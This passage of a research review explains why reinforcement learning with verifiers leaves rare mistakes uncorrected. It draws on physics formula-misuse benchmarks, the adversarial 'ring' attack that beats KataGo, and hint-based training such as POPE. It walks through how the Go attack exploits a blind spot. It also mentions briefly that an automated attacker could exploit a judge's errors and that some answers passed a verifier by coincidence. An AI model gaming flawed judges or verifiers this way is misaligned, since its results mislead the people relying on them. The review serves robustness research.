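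Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average success rate, so raising one problem from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising another from 98% to 99%. The first change doubles the chance of solving a hard problem, while the second makes little practical difference. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes maximising the logarithm of the success rate instead, under which every doubling counts equally. The logarithm can also be written as a sum over numbers of attempts:

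log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

The first term contains the probability that one sample fails, the second that two samples both fail, and so on, so the objective rewards coverage at every number of samples. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first term. Training can't estimate infinitely many terms, but the method, MaxRL, includes more of them as the number of samples per problem grows.

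In practice, MaxRL changes one line of the training program. It divides each sample's difference from the group's average reward by that average, where GRPO divides by the standard deviation. For k correct samples out of G, this changes the multiplier on the update from √(k(G − k))/G to 1 − k/G. In a group of eight, the multipliers are:

| Correct samples | GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
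| 1 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

GRPO gives a problem with one correct sample the same weight as a problem with seven, while MaxRL gives the harder problem seven times the weight of the easier one. This shifts training away from problems the model has nearly mastered.

In a test on GSM8K, a 360-million-parameter model trained for up to 50 passes through the same problems. GRPO's single-sample accuracy peaked after about 10 passes, and its coverage fell far below the base model's. MaxRL learned more slowly but overtook GRPO after about 30 passes, and its coverage stayed above the base model's for much of the run.

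The researchers also trained 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested each on four benchmarks. In seven of the eight comparisons, MaxRL had higher coverage than both the base model and the GRPO-trained model, while its single-sample accuracy was similar to GRPO's or better. With a perfect verifier to pick out correct answers, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same coverage. Training on verified answers therefore does not have to reduce coverage, at least for models of this size and runs of 1,000 steps.

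Other methods change which samples the model learns from. Yu, Jang and Yu (2026) branch solutions at uncertain sentences, adapt the sampling to each problem's difficulty and reward branches that differ in meaning (*Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*). They report better results than other methods, especially in coverage. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) has the model continue partial solutions written by smaller, weaker models, which can lead it to approaches it would rarely start on its own. The gains over standard RLVR were larger when the model had more attempts.

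MaxRL gives more weight to a rare success, but when every sample in a group is wrong, its update is zero, as in GRPO. A model that always applies the wrong formula to a physics problem therefore gets no correction from that problem.

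## Physics problems where the model keeps using the wrong formula

When the carbon dioxide in the air rises slightly, the extra heating of the planet is almost proportional to the rise. Climate scientists call this extra heating radiative forcing and measure it in watts per square metre. For a rise from concentration C₀ to C, a common shortcut estimates it as

S(C − C₀),

where S is the forcing per extra part per million at the starting concentration. Starting from 280 parts per million, S is 5.35/280, or about 0.019. But each further part per million adds less than the one before, so a large rise needs the formula

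S × C₀ × ln(C/C₀).

For a rise to 285 parts per million, the linear formula gives 0.096 and the logarithmic one 0.095, so either is accurate enough. For a doubling to 560, they give 5.35 and 3.71. A model that uses the linear formula for a doubling overestimates the forcing by 44% every time, even if its arithmetic is correct.

*Physical Regime Changes Expose Formula Misuse in Large Language Models* (Ran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built from 72 cases like this, which it calls mechanisms. Most come from atmospheric science. Each mechanism has an *inside* version, where the standard formula holds, and an *outside* version, where a change in one quantity makes it fail. A third version adds the correct formula to the outside problem, and a fourth adds only a warning that the standard formula doesn't hold. Each mechanism has 20 sets of numbers. The model answers by writing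 a program, which the benchmark runs. An answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the reference value.

Ran and colleagues tested nine open models with up to 31 billion parameters, seven of them with reasoning both on and off. Accuracy was 13 to 57 percentage points lower on outside problems than on inside problems. Many of the errors followed the same rule, with 32% to 69% of the wrong outside answers falling within 2% of the value from the standard formula. Adding the correct formula closed most of the gap, but the warning alone recovered at most 8.4 points.

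Models could sometimes tell that a formula was invalid without being able to replace it. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters, judged the standard formula invalid on 32% of outside problems and 6% of inside ones. Yet about half of its wrong answers on outside problems matched the standard formula's value, whether or not it had judged the formula valid. In a test on 17 mechanisms, it often didn't come up with the right formula but could do the calculation when given it. It solved 23% of the outside problems unaided, 54% with a handbook of 60 formulas, and 97% with only the right formula.

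Different models can also make the same mistake. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) changed one condition in textbook problems and calculated in advance the wrong value that the familiar method would then give. In the clearest case, seven of nine model configurations returned that value.

These mistakes are much rarer when strong models reason at length. With reasoning off, GPT-5.5 solved 78% of 46 altered textbook problems and DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 57%. With reasoning on, they solved 97% to 99%. The training experiments below used models of 8 and 9 billion parameters with reasoning off.

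### Better results overall

Training with a verifier generally improved physics performance. Ran and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with DAPO on 190 textbook problems and versions of them with new numbers. The model wrote eight programs per problem.

| Problems not used in training | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Similar to the training problems | 23.8 |
| From two textbooks left out of training | 24.1 |
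| From hydrology, soil science, environmental chemistry and ecology | 19.3 |

Accuracy rose on all nine test sets in all four training runs. With random rewards, accuracy changed by between −3.9 and +3.0 points, so the gains depended on the verifier.

To see which mistakes training corrects, Ran and colleagues then trained models directly on 70 of the mechanisms, without giving them the formulas. They split the mechanisms into two parts, keeping related ones together, and trained on one part at a time. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on the 46 altered textbook problems rose from 34.8% to 54.9%, close to that of the much larger DeepSeek V4 Flash with reasoning off. But on outside problems from the part it hadn't trained on, Qwen3-8B gained only 2 to 9 points.

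### Mechanisms with no correct samples

Before this training, Ran and colleagues drew 1,280 samples per mechanism, 64 for each of its 20 outside problems. Qwen3-8B never produced a correct answer for 14 mechanisms, and reinforcement learning alone failed to teach it 13 of these under any reward they tried. They counted a mechanism as learned if the model solved at least half of its outside problems. Qwen3.5-9B had five mechanisms with no correct answers and learned two, so training repaired 3 of 19 across both models.

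Among mechanisms with some correct samples, the more common ones were usually easier to learn. The table covers mechanisms for which the base model solved fewer than half of the outside problems.

| Correct samples before training | Learned by Qwen3-8B | Learned by Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5% | 6 of 32 | 4 of 9 |
| 0.5% to 2% | 10 of 14 | 2 of 3 |
| 2% to 10% | 7 of 9 | 2 of 4 |
| Over 10% | 10 of 10 | 16 of 16 |

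DAPO requires each group of samples to contain both right and wrong answers. For a group of eight, the chance of this is about 4% when 0.5% of samples are correct, 15% at 2%, and 57% at 10%. The results for Qwen3-8B follow the same pattern. Those for Qwen3.5-9B are less regular, but its two middle rows contain only seven mechanisms.

A model can sometimes learn a problem that no sample solved before training. None of the three base models in the training experiments solved the outside version of the carbon dioxide problem, yet Qwen3.5-9B learned it. If each sample had a one in a thousand chance of being correct, 1,280 samples would still all be wrong 28% of the time. The model may also have learned something useful from other problems.

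Some of the rare correct answers were right by coincidence. Suppose a program kept the linear formula but used the slope at 420 parts per million, halfway through the doubling. It would get 3.57, close enough to 3.71 to pass. For a fourfold rise, using the slope at the halfway point would give 6.42 instead of 7.42 and fail. When Ran and colleagues reran the rare successful programs with new numbers, only about half still gave correct answers. Counting only those that did strengthened the link between early success and later learning.

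### Different rewards and longer training

Ran and colleagues tried a stricter reward that gave half credit for a correct outside answer and full credit only if the same program also solved the matching inside problem. The stricter reward raised accuracy on the training mechanisms by 3.1 points over the ordinary reward, a difference that could be due to chance (95% interval −0.5 to 7.7). Since a wrong outside answer still earned nothing, a group of eight of them still had no effect on training.

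Another reward gave some credit for correctly judging whether the standard formula applied, so one wrong answer could score higher than another. This improved the models' judgments, even on mechanisms they hadn't trained on. But a correct judgment doesn't provide the missing formula, and the models still didn't learn the 13 mechanisms.

Longer training didn't help either. Ran and colleagues continued one Qwen3-8B run for another 200 steps on eight mechanisms it had failed to learn, sampling each problem about ten times as often as before, but it still learned none of them. For seven of the eight, roughly 8,500 outside samples per mechanism included no correct answer, which suggests a success rate below about 1 in 2,800.

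Switching to another model would help with some mechanisms but not others. Ran and colleagues ranked the mechanisms by how often each base model solved their outside problems within 64 samples. The rankings for Qwen3-8B and Ministral 3 8B, which comes from a different developer, had a correlation of 0.78 (1 would mean the same order). The correlation between Qwen3-8B and the newer Qwen3.5-9B was 0.47. All three models missed the carbon dioxide problem, a similar one about methane, and one about how much water vapour warm air can hold. Using a larger model didn't reliably help. Qwen3.5-27B never solved the problems for five mechanisms, three of which Qwen3.5-9B had also missed.

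### Counting groups with a success

A single success may not be enough for a model to change its habits. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied how many successes it takes, using an artificial world where they could control the habit. A model has to open a locked chest with a key or a hammer. Normally, the key works four times in five and the hammer never works. In 5% of games the lock has changed and only the hammer works, but a failed key looks the same in both cases.

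After two failures with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2²) = 0.57,

so the hammer is the better choice. The researchers trained small models from scratch on nine million written-out games and varied how often the players switched tools in time. When timely switches were rare, the models learned to keep trying the key, much as the physics models kept using the standard formula.

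The models then trained with a simple form of GRPO on nine kinds of obstacle, each with its own usual tool. Of 210 training runs, 138 learned to switch tools on none of the obstacles, 53 on all nine, and 19 on some. When switching was too rare for the models to learn, training made it rarer, because it kept rewarding the usual tool in ordinary games.

The best predictor of success was the number of groups expected to contain at least one attempt that switched in time and won. If the base model has probability qᵢ of doing this on the problem in group i, and each group has N attempts, the expected number is

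Σ [1 − (1 − qᵢ)^N], summed over all groups in the run.

About one run in ten succeeded when this number was 10, half when it was 35, and nine in ten when it was 80.

The number of attempts predicted success less well. With 102,400 attempts in total, 9 of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256. The larger groups covered only 400 problems, of which about 20 had a changed lock. A second winner in the same group adds little, so most of the extra attempts were wasted. Showing the same 400 problems eight times created new groups, and all 10 runs succeeded.

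A larger budget also made rarer switches learnable. No run had learned a switch that appeared in only 1 of 232 relevant decisions in the original games. With four or eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned it, and the fitted curve gave 15.1. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues fitted the curve to 400 runs that included these 20, so the match isn't an independent test of the curve. They also tried twelve changes to the training recipe, covering the learning rate, optimiser, form of GRPO and model size. In every setting, the expected number of successful groups predicted learning better than the number of attempts or distinct problems, although some changes doubled or tripled the number of successful groups needed.

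### From one in a thousand to one in a million

Suppose a training run draws 10,000 groups of 16 samples, and the model has the same success rate p on every problem. The expected number of groups with a success is

10,000 × [1 − (1 − p)^16].

If one sample in a thousand is correct, the expected number of groups containing a success is about 159. If one in a million is correct, the expected number is 0.16, and the chance that any group contains a success is about 15%. At that rate, it would take about 2.2 million groups, or 35 million samples, to get 35 successful groups on average.

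The calculation assumes that p stays fixed, but practice on related problems can raise it. In one run in the artificial world, the model never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle during training, but it still learned to use the tool on that kind by practicing on the other kinds.

This sort of transfer was unusually easy because every obstacle could be overcome the same way, by trying the other tool after the usual one failed. Physics mechanisms often need different formulas, so success with one may not help with another. The models in the artificial world also had at most 85 million parameters and a vocabulary of 108 tokens. The threshold of 35 therefore can't be applied to a large model's physics training. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues considered testing the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3, but they couldn't run the training because the model won only 60% of ordinary games, mostly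 because it gave invalid replies.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) reports a related threshold in 100-million-parameter models. The experiments varied how much of the original training data presented simple arithmetic in a particular setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. Reinforcement learning failed to extend the models' skills to that setting when 0% or 0.1% of the data used it, but succeeded from about 1%. This threshold is based on earlier exposure rather than successful groups, so the two numbers aren't comparable.

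### Making the first success possible

Ran and colleagues also tested whether a few worked examples could make 17 resistant mechanisms learnable. Qwen3-8B rarely solved problems involving these mechanisms, and reinforcement learning alone had failed to teach them. Given the correct formula in its prompt, the base model wrote programs for the problems, and a verifier selected the ones that worked. They randomly assigned each mechanism 0, 1, 2 or 4 of these examples, trained the model to produce the programs without seeing the formula, and then applied the usual reinforcement learning. They repeated the experiment with a new assignment.

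The model learned the mechanism in 16 of 26 cases with examples and none of 8 without. With one example, average accuracy was 3.3% before reinforcement learning and 55.0% afterwards. At a 3.3% success rate, about one in four groups of eight answers contains a correct one, so the example can work by giving reinforcement learning a correct answer to reward. A smaller repeat with Ministral 3 8B had results in the same direction but was inconclusive. Ministral learned one mechanism without examples of it, because general training on its own correct solutions had already raised its success rate on that mechanism from zero to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

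How training presented the formula mattered. When training stated the formula in a sentence instead of a program, accuracy changed by 6.5 points, which could be due to chance, and the model rarely used the formula in its solutions. A more direct method put the correct formula in the prompt of a teacher, a frozen copy of the base model, and trained a student model to match the teacher's token probabilities as the student wrote its own programs. On seven mechanisms that the student had never solved, its accuracy rose from 0% to 70.7%. It stayed at 0% when the teacher's prompt contained a formula for a different mechanism.

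Partial credit can also lead to a first success. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on programming puzzles in an invented language. The base model had solved none of them in 128 samples. Rewarding programs for each test they passed raised the rate of complete solutions slightly, though it stayed below 1%. When the researchers then rewarded only complete solutions, little seemed to happen for about 450 steps before accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Each step used 48 groups of 16 samples, so even a success rate of 0.1% would have produced about 340 groups with at least one correct program in that time. A physics problem with a single numerical answer has no separate tests to pass, so partial credit would require checks on the intermediate steps.

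Training on easier problems helps only if they require the right method. In Prakash and Buvanesh's *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model had to find a path through a network with ten branches of ten points each. It never succeeded, even with training methods designed to reward useful steps or encourage varied attempts. It learned the task when the training data also included networks with five branches of five points, but not when the added networks had only two branches, because it then learned to explore two branches and give an answer.

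Inside problems may cause similar trouble in physics. The standard formula solves these easier problems, so training rewards the model for using it, a habit that fails on outside problems, where conditions change. The correct formula often works on both kinds, as the logarithmic one does for carbon dioxide, but a model that never uses it can't be rewarded for it. After reinforcement learning, the model was more accurate overall, but on mechanisms left out of training, the share of wrong outside answers that matched the standard formula rose from 31% to about 51%.

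## A Go program that self-play left with a blind spot

Even with a perfect verifier, a model can't learn a formula it never tries. The same limit appears in Go, where a program can create its own practice by playing against itself. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) describes Go as having deterministic rules and a single reward at the end, for a win or a loss. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program of its time, trained on more than 50 million games against itself and became far stronger than any human. Yet in 2022 researchers built an opponent that beat KataGo in almost every game, even though human beginners could beat that opponent. KataGo had misjudged a pattern that rarely comes up in normal play.

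### How KataGo learns and chooses moves

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a board, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its *liberties*. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins, so capturing one large group can decide a game.

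KataGo's neural network makes two estimates for any position. Its *policy* gives a probability for each possible next move, and its *value* is the estimated chance of winning. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses both to look ahead. Each step of the search, called a *visit*, follows a line of play from the current position, adds one new position at the end, and evaluates it with the network. At each of KataGo's turns along the line, the search picks the move with the highest

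average value + α × policy × √(visits to all moves here) / (1 + visits to this move).

The average covers all the positions searched so far beneath that move. The second term is larger for moves with a high policy probability but few visits, and the constant α sets its weight. On the opponent's turns, the search uses the same network to look for the move that is worst for KataGo. After the search, KataGo usually plays the move with the most visits.

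In self-play training, KataGo plays both sides. Training adjusts the network's policy to match the moves the search favored, and its value estimate to predict who won. A better network makes the search stronger, which provides better moves to learn from. Every finished game has a winner and a loser, so training never stalls because all rewards are identical, as GRPO does when every sample is wrong. But the results provide information only about the positions those games reach.

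### Training an opponent to find mistakes

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the attacker, to beat a fixed version of KataGo. The attacker started with random parameters and learned much as KataGo had, except that it learned only from its own moves and its search used KataGo's policy to predict KataGo's replies. It could therefore plan to exploit mistakes that KataGo would make but a good player would not. The attacker first trained against early, weak versions of KataGo. As its win rate rose, it played stronger versions, and then versions that used more search.

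The first attacker beat KataGo, which was playing without search, by getting it to pass while behind on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule about passing and trained a new attacker, which found a more serious weakness. The new attacker places a small group that looks doomed and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. It then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, a move that even a beginner might find, but it typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

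The table shows results against the strongest KataGo network of mid-2022, without the passing rule. The attacker used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With more than about 128 visits, KataGo plays better than any human. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. More search made KataGo lose less often, but it still lost most games. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

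Training the attacker took 14% as much computation as training KataGo, but the attacker played Go badly. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and it ranked at about a beginner's level on a public Go server. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and beginners beat the attacker, so a single rating of playing strength can't capture this kind of weakness.

Other programs had the same weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a player of the attacker's general strength would normally win none. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method from the attacker's games and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then on the server. Pelrine also beat that program after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which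 a professional would almost never lose. Other people later used the method against several more programs.

### Why search and self-play missed it

Search relies on the network's own evaluations, so it can repeat the network's mistake. Suppose a move leads to the loss of a ring, and the search has evaluated 1,000 positions beneath it. If the network rates 990 of them as 99% wins and correctly rates only ten as lost, the average is still 98%. Further visits shift toward the losing line, so a long enough search will find the loss.

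To measure how long this takes, Wang and colleagues chose ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight. But an attacker trained against more search set deeper traps. When this attacker beat KataGo at ten million visits, KataGo's fatal mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in games against less search. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

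Self-play has a related problem, because both players use the same network. The network rates building the trap as a losing plan because it means giving up much of the board, so neither side is likely to try it. If a ring appears, the opponent is unlikely to attack it, because the network rates it as safe. The ring then survives, and the game's result seems to confirm the mistaken rating.

In theory, self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. The proofs assume that players keep finding the best reply to each other's past play, but KataGo can make only the improvements that its own search finds.

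This explanation is an inference from how the training works, but several measurements support parts of it. When Wang and colleagues changed one or two stones to break a ring, many versions of KataGo evaluated the position very differently, although the change barely affected the score or the best moves. The ring shape itself therefore causes the misjudgment. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggests that information about liberties travels around the ring and the network counts the same liberties repeatedly. Wang and colleagues found parts of the network that respond to rings, but they did not test Wu's suggestion.

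More self-play did not remove the weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained two new networks from scratch and tested them during training. Both became vulnerable early and showed no sign of becoming less vulnerable as they grew stronger.

The best evidence that KataGo lacked the right experience comes from a change Wu made to its training in December 2022. About one self-play game in 1,250 now started from a hand-picked position with a ring, while the scoring stayed the same. Five months later, the attacker that had won every game against KataGo without search won only 6%. But after further training, the attacker used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the new network at 4,096 visits, so KataGo had learned to handle particular rings but not rings in general.

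### Three attempted repairs

Tseng and colleagues tested whether more of this training, or a different approach, would remove the blind spot. They first attacked official KataGo networks trained for longer on chosen positions. The December 2023 network never lost to the original attacker, but new attackers beat it. One of them did so without a ring, by tricking KataGo into giving away two stones, after which it can't recapture because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position. Wu added positions from the new attacks to the training. By May 2024, one attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% and the other's from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which beat the May 2024 network with a larger ring.

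The second repair alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. The final network won most games against each earlier attacker but lost most games to the next one at 4,096 visits. It was also somewhat weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of games to the original network. Finding the attacks took about 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them, which limited the number of rounds.

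The third repair replaced the network's architecture. Most Go programs use convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points step by step, and this might make a large ring hard to follow. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached the level of top human players, but an adapted attacker beat it too. The original attacker, which had never trained against the transformer, still won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

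| Repair | New attack | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen positions, December 2023 | two-stone trick | 91% at 512 visits |
| Chosen positions, December 2023 | ring | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| Chosen positions, May 2024 | larger ring | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, from the next round | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, from a separately trained attacker | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
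| Vision transformer | ring | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The repairs made attacks harder, and some of the new attacks worked only when KataGo did little search. But all of them relied on mistakes that an amateur could easily avoid.

The transformer was also vulnerable, so convolution can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, though they did not compare it with another training method and could not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. A second weakness fits their suspicion. The transformer lost one of three games against professionals, largely because of a complicated opening called the flying dagger. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo had overcome this weakness by training on hand-built positions, which the transformer's training did not include.

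### Evidence since 2024

The May 2024 network was the newest that Tseng and colleagues attacked, and they did not test the larger KataGo networks that began to appear that month. They think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program, if finding attacks took less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster method, MADRID, which searches for situations that defeat a program without training an attacker.

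In August 2026, Ke Jie, a former world champion, said in a livestream that people could beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing chaotic moves, even after giving them nine stones. 凤凰网's report *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) names no network or test, and his claim does not measure the ring weakness in today's programs. His description resembles the ring attack, so he may have been referring to the older results.

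In July, the Korean professional Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start. KataGo had 20 seconds per move. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper article, reports that Shin lost the first game and won the second by protecting his early lead. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reports that he won the series. The match shows how large a head start a top player needs in ordinary play, not whether KataGo still misjudges rings. The measured evidence indicates that KataGo became harder to attack between 2022 and 2024 but did not become robust. How much its larger networks have improved is uncertain.

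### What carries over to language models

In Go, as in language-model training with correct rewards, training corrects only the mistakes it exposes, but mistakes stay hidden in different ways. In self-play, the program's own choices determine which positions it practises, so a misjudgment can keep it away from the positions that would expose the error. In RLVR, a developer usually supplies the questions, so the model has to attempt them, but it may never produce a correct solution.

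An attacker provides an external signal because it reaches positions that KataGo's own games would not, and the rules determine who won. Ran and colleagues did something similar by hand when they altered physics problems so that the familiar formula no longer worked. An automated attacker would be harder to build for most language tasks because they lack exact outcomes. If a judge decides when the model is wrong, the attacker may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of finding the model's.

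The win rates also don't apply to language models. They measure how often KataGo fails against an opponent that looks for its errors, and rings rarely appear in ordinary games. But a language model that uses the linear formula for a doubling of carbon dioxide will give the wrong answer to anyone who asks.

Tseng and colleagues argue that robustness should be easier to achieve in Go than elsewhere, because the programs are very strong and an attacker has a limited set of legal moves. The failed repairs are therefore a warning for broader systems. But unlike KataGo, a language model can use an explanation. A person can tell a novice how to defend against the ring attack, whereas KataGo had to learn from new games. The physics models did much better once the prompt contained the correct formula, though someone first had to know which formula they needed.

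## Starting the model partway through a correct solution

Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, finds a correct answer to fewer than half of the roughly 17,000 DAPO problems in 32 attempts per problem, each up to 16,000 tokens long. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure to show how many problems the model cannot learn from in ordinary reinforcement learning, because every attempt fails. Many of these problems come with a written solution, so the paper's method, privileged on-policy exploration (POPE), shows the model the beginning of that solution and rewards it for completing the rest correctly.

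### How a hint leads to a reward

Qu and colleagues collected 256 hard problems from the DAPO set and two other collections. The model had failed each one 128 times, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt, so it had rarely failed just because it ran out of tokens. Each problem had a reference solution, written by a person or a stronger model.

To choose a hint, they cut the reference solution at several evenly spaced points and had the model continue from each. They kept the shortest opening from which the model reached the correct answer at least once. If none worked, they used a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.

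The model trains on the hard problems both with and without hints, in equal numbers. The prompt with the hint includes an instruction to study the partial solution and continue from where it stops. The model writes eight samples per prompt, and a program compares their final answers with the known one. With the hint, some samples succeed and others fail, so GRPO's advantages are no longer all zero. The hint is part of the prompt, so training changes the probability of the model's own continuation and doesn't teach the model to copy the hint.

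### From hinted to unhinted problems

After training, the model has to solve problems without hints. Suppose a solution needs an unusual first step that the model takes once in 1,000 attempts, and that after taking it, the model completes the solution once in 100 attempts. Without a hint, it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. If a hint supplies the first step, about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. If training on those groups raises the completion rate to one in two, the success rate without a hint rises to one in 2,000, even though the first step is as rare as before. Training on a success without the hint then makes the first step more likely too.

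Qu and colleagues explain the transfer similarly, but they also think hinted practice can make the first step more likely. Reasoning models often revisit earlier work, so a hinted sample may restate the hint's ideas in the model's own words, and rewarding that sample makes those words more likely. To test this, they told the model not to repeat, paraphrase or mention anything in the hint. It then solved more problems with hints but fewer without them. A model can therefore learn to depend on a hint, and it depends on the hint less when it reworks the hint's ideas.

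In *PIVOT*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Survo, a puzzle in which the player fills a grid with numbers to match given row and column totals. Practising from partial solutions helped little, even when they were correct. The model learned much more when training also moved its token probabilities on the partial solution toward those of the stronger model that wrote it. This made the first step itself more likely, whereas POPE leaves that to chance. The model was smaller than the one Qu and colleagues used, so the result doesn't contradict theirs.

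Yang and colleagues then let the student write 512 tokens before the stronger model temporarily took over. Single-sample accuracy on Minesweeper puzzles was 19.3%, up from 14.8% when the hint came at the start. The gain disappeared when the stronger model also wrote the first 512 tokens, so the benefit came from building on the student's own attempt. Waiting for 2,048 tokens lowered accuracy to 12.5%, partly because the student often had too few tokens left to finish.

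### Gains over ordinary training

The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved without hints after each kind of training. HMMT is a student mathematics competition. Qu and colleagues estimated the results on the hard problems from 64 samples per problem and allowed up to 32,768 tokens per sample on both tests.

| Training problems | Hard problems, 1 sample | Hard problems, 16 samples | HMMT 2025, 1 sample | HMMT 2025, 16 samples |
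|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.6 | 7.4 | 29.1 | 53.0 |
| Hard | 13.6 | 32.9 | 31.0 | 63.8 |
| Hard, half with hints | 15.5 | 42.5 | 37.8 | 67.5 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 37.0 | 60.1 |
| Hard, half with hints, and 1,000 easy | 14.0 | 36.4 | 40.5 | 70.4 |

Most of the improvement on the hard problems came without hints. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of problems solved within 16 samples by 25.5 points, and hints added another 9.6 points, or about 25 problems. Ordinary training could start because the base model could occasionally solve some of these problems. It had missed all of them in 128 earlier samples, but solved 7.4% of them within 16 new ones.

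The hard problems were also the training problems, so a model could score well partly by memorising answers. On HMMT, a fairer test, hints added 6.8 points with one sample. On AIME 2025, they added 3.5 points with one sample and 1.2 with 16.

### More randomness and easier problems

Qu and colleagues first tried methods that need no reference solution. An *entropy bonus* rewards the model for spreading its probability over more tokens, which should lead it to try new approaches. The model solved about the same share of hard problems within eight samples as it did with ordinary training, while its choice of tokens became increasingly random. Extra randomness also disturbs routine steps. If a solution has 1,000 routine tokens and the model gets each right 99.9% of the time, it gets all of them right in 37% of attempts. At 99% per token, that falls to 0.004%.

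Loosening GRPO's clipping limit, so that a rare success could change the model more, also made the model's outputs more random but didn't help it solve more problems. Qu and colleagues argue that one update is too small to make a rare solution likely, and that it mostly makes the model less certain by taking probability away from its usual tokens.

They also tried rewarding coverage directly. Their formula gives wrong samples part of the reward when another sample in the group is correct. In a group of eight with one correct sample, training for coverage with four attempts gives each wrong sample three-sevenths of the correct one's reward. This encourages variety but weakens the signal from rare successes. If all eight are wrong, every reward is still zero. The model solved fewer hard problems as the objective allowed for more attempts.

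Adding easy problems made the results on hard problems worse, even though easy problems provide plenty of rewards. With 256 easy problems in the mix, single-sample accuracy on the hard ones fell from 13.6% to 8.2%, and with 1,000 it fell to 2.2%. Qu and colleagues attribute this to *ray interference*, in which progress on problems that already earn rewards holds back progress on the others. Part of the drop may simply come from training less on the hard problems. With a fixed number of training steps, adding 1,000 easy problems leaves the hard ones only a fifth of the training. In the run with hints, hard problems made up a third of the training, counting both versions, so the two runs differ in more than the hints.

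A test that paired one hard problem with one easy problem is better evidence of interference. An unrelated easy problem slowed learning on the hard one much more than a related easy problem did, although the two easy problems were about equally difficult. Easier problems helped Abdulsalam and colleagues' string-rewriting model, but in that case the same shortcuts solved both easy and hard problems.

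### Copying complete solutions

When Qu and colleagues trained the model to reproduce their full reference solutions, it solved only 2.0% of the hard problems with one sample, and its HMMT score fell to 24.5%, below the base model's. They attribute this to the difference in style between the reference solutions and the model's own reasoning. Training it to reproduce the hint followed by one of its own successful continuations worked better, at 5.1%, but still not as well as ordinary reinforcement learning.

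Training a student model to copy another model's solutions can work when the solutions suit the student. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions gained coverage, and those solutions contain the kind of long reasoning the student is meant to produce. *SWE-growth* (2026) reports a small success with software tasks. The student had failed every attempt at five tasks, but after 12 training steps on a stronger model's verified solutions, it solved three of them in some attempts.

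### Explaining a known answer

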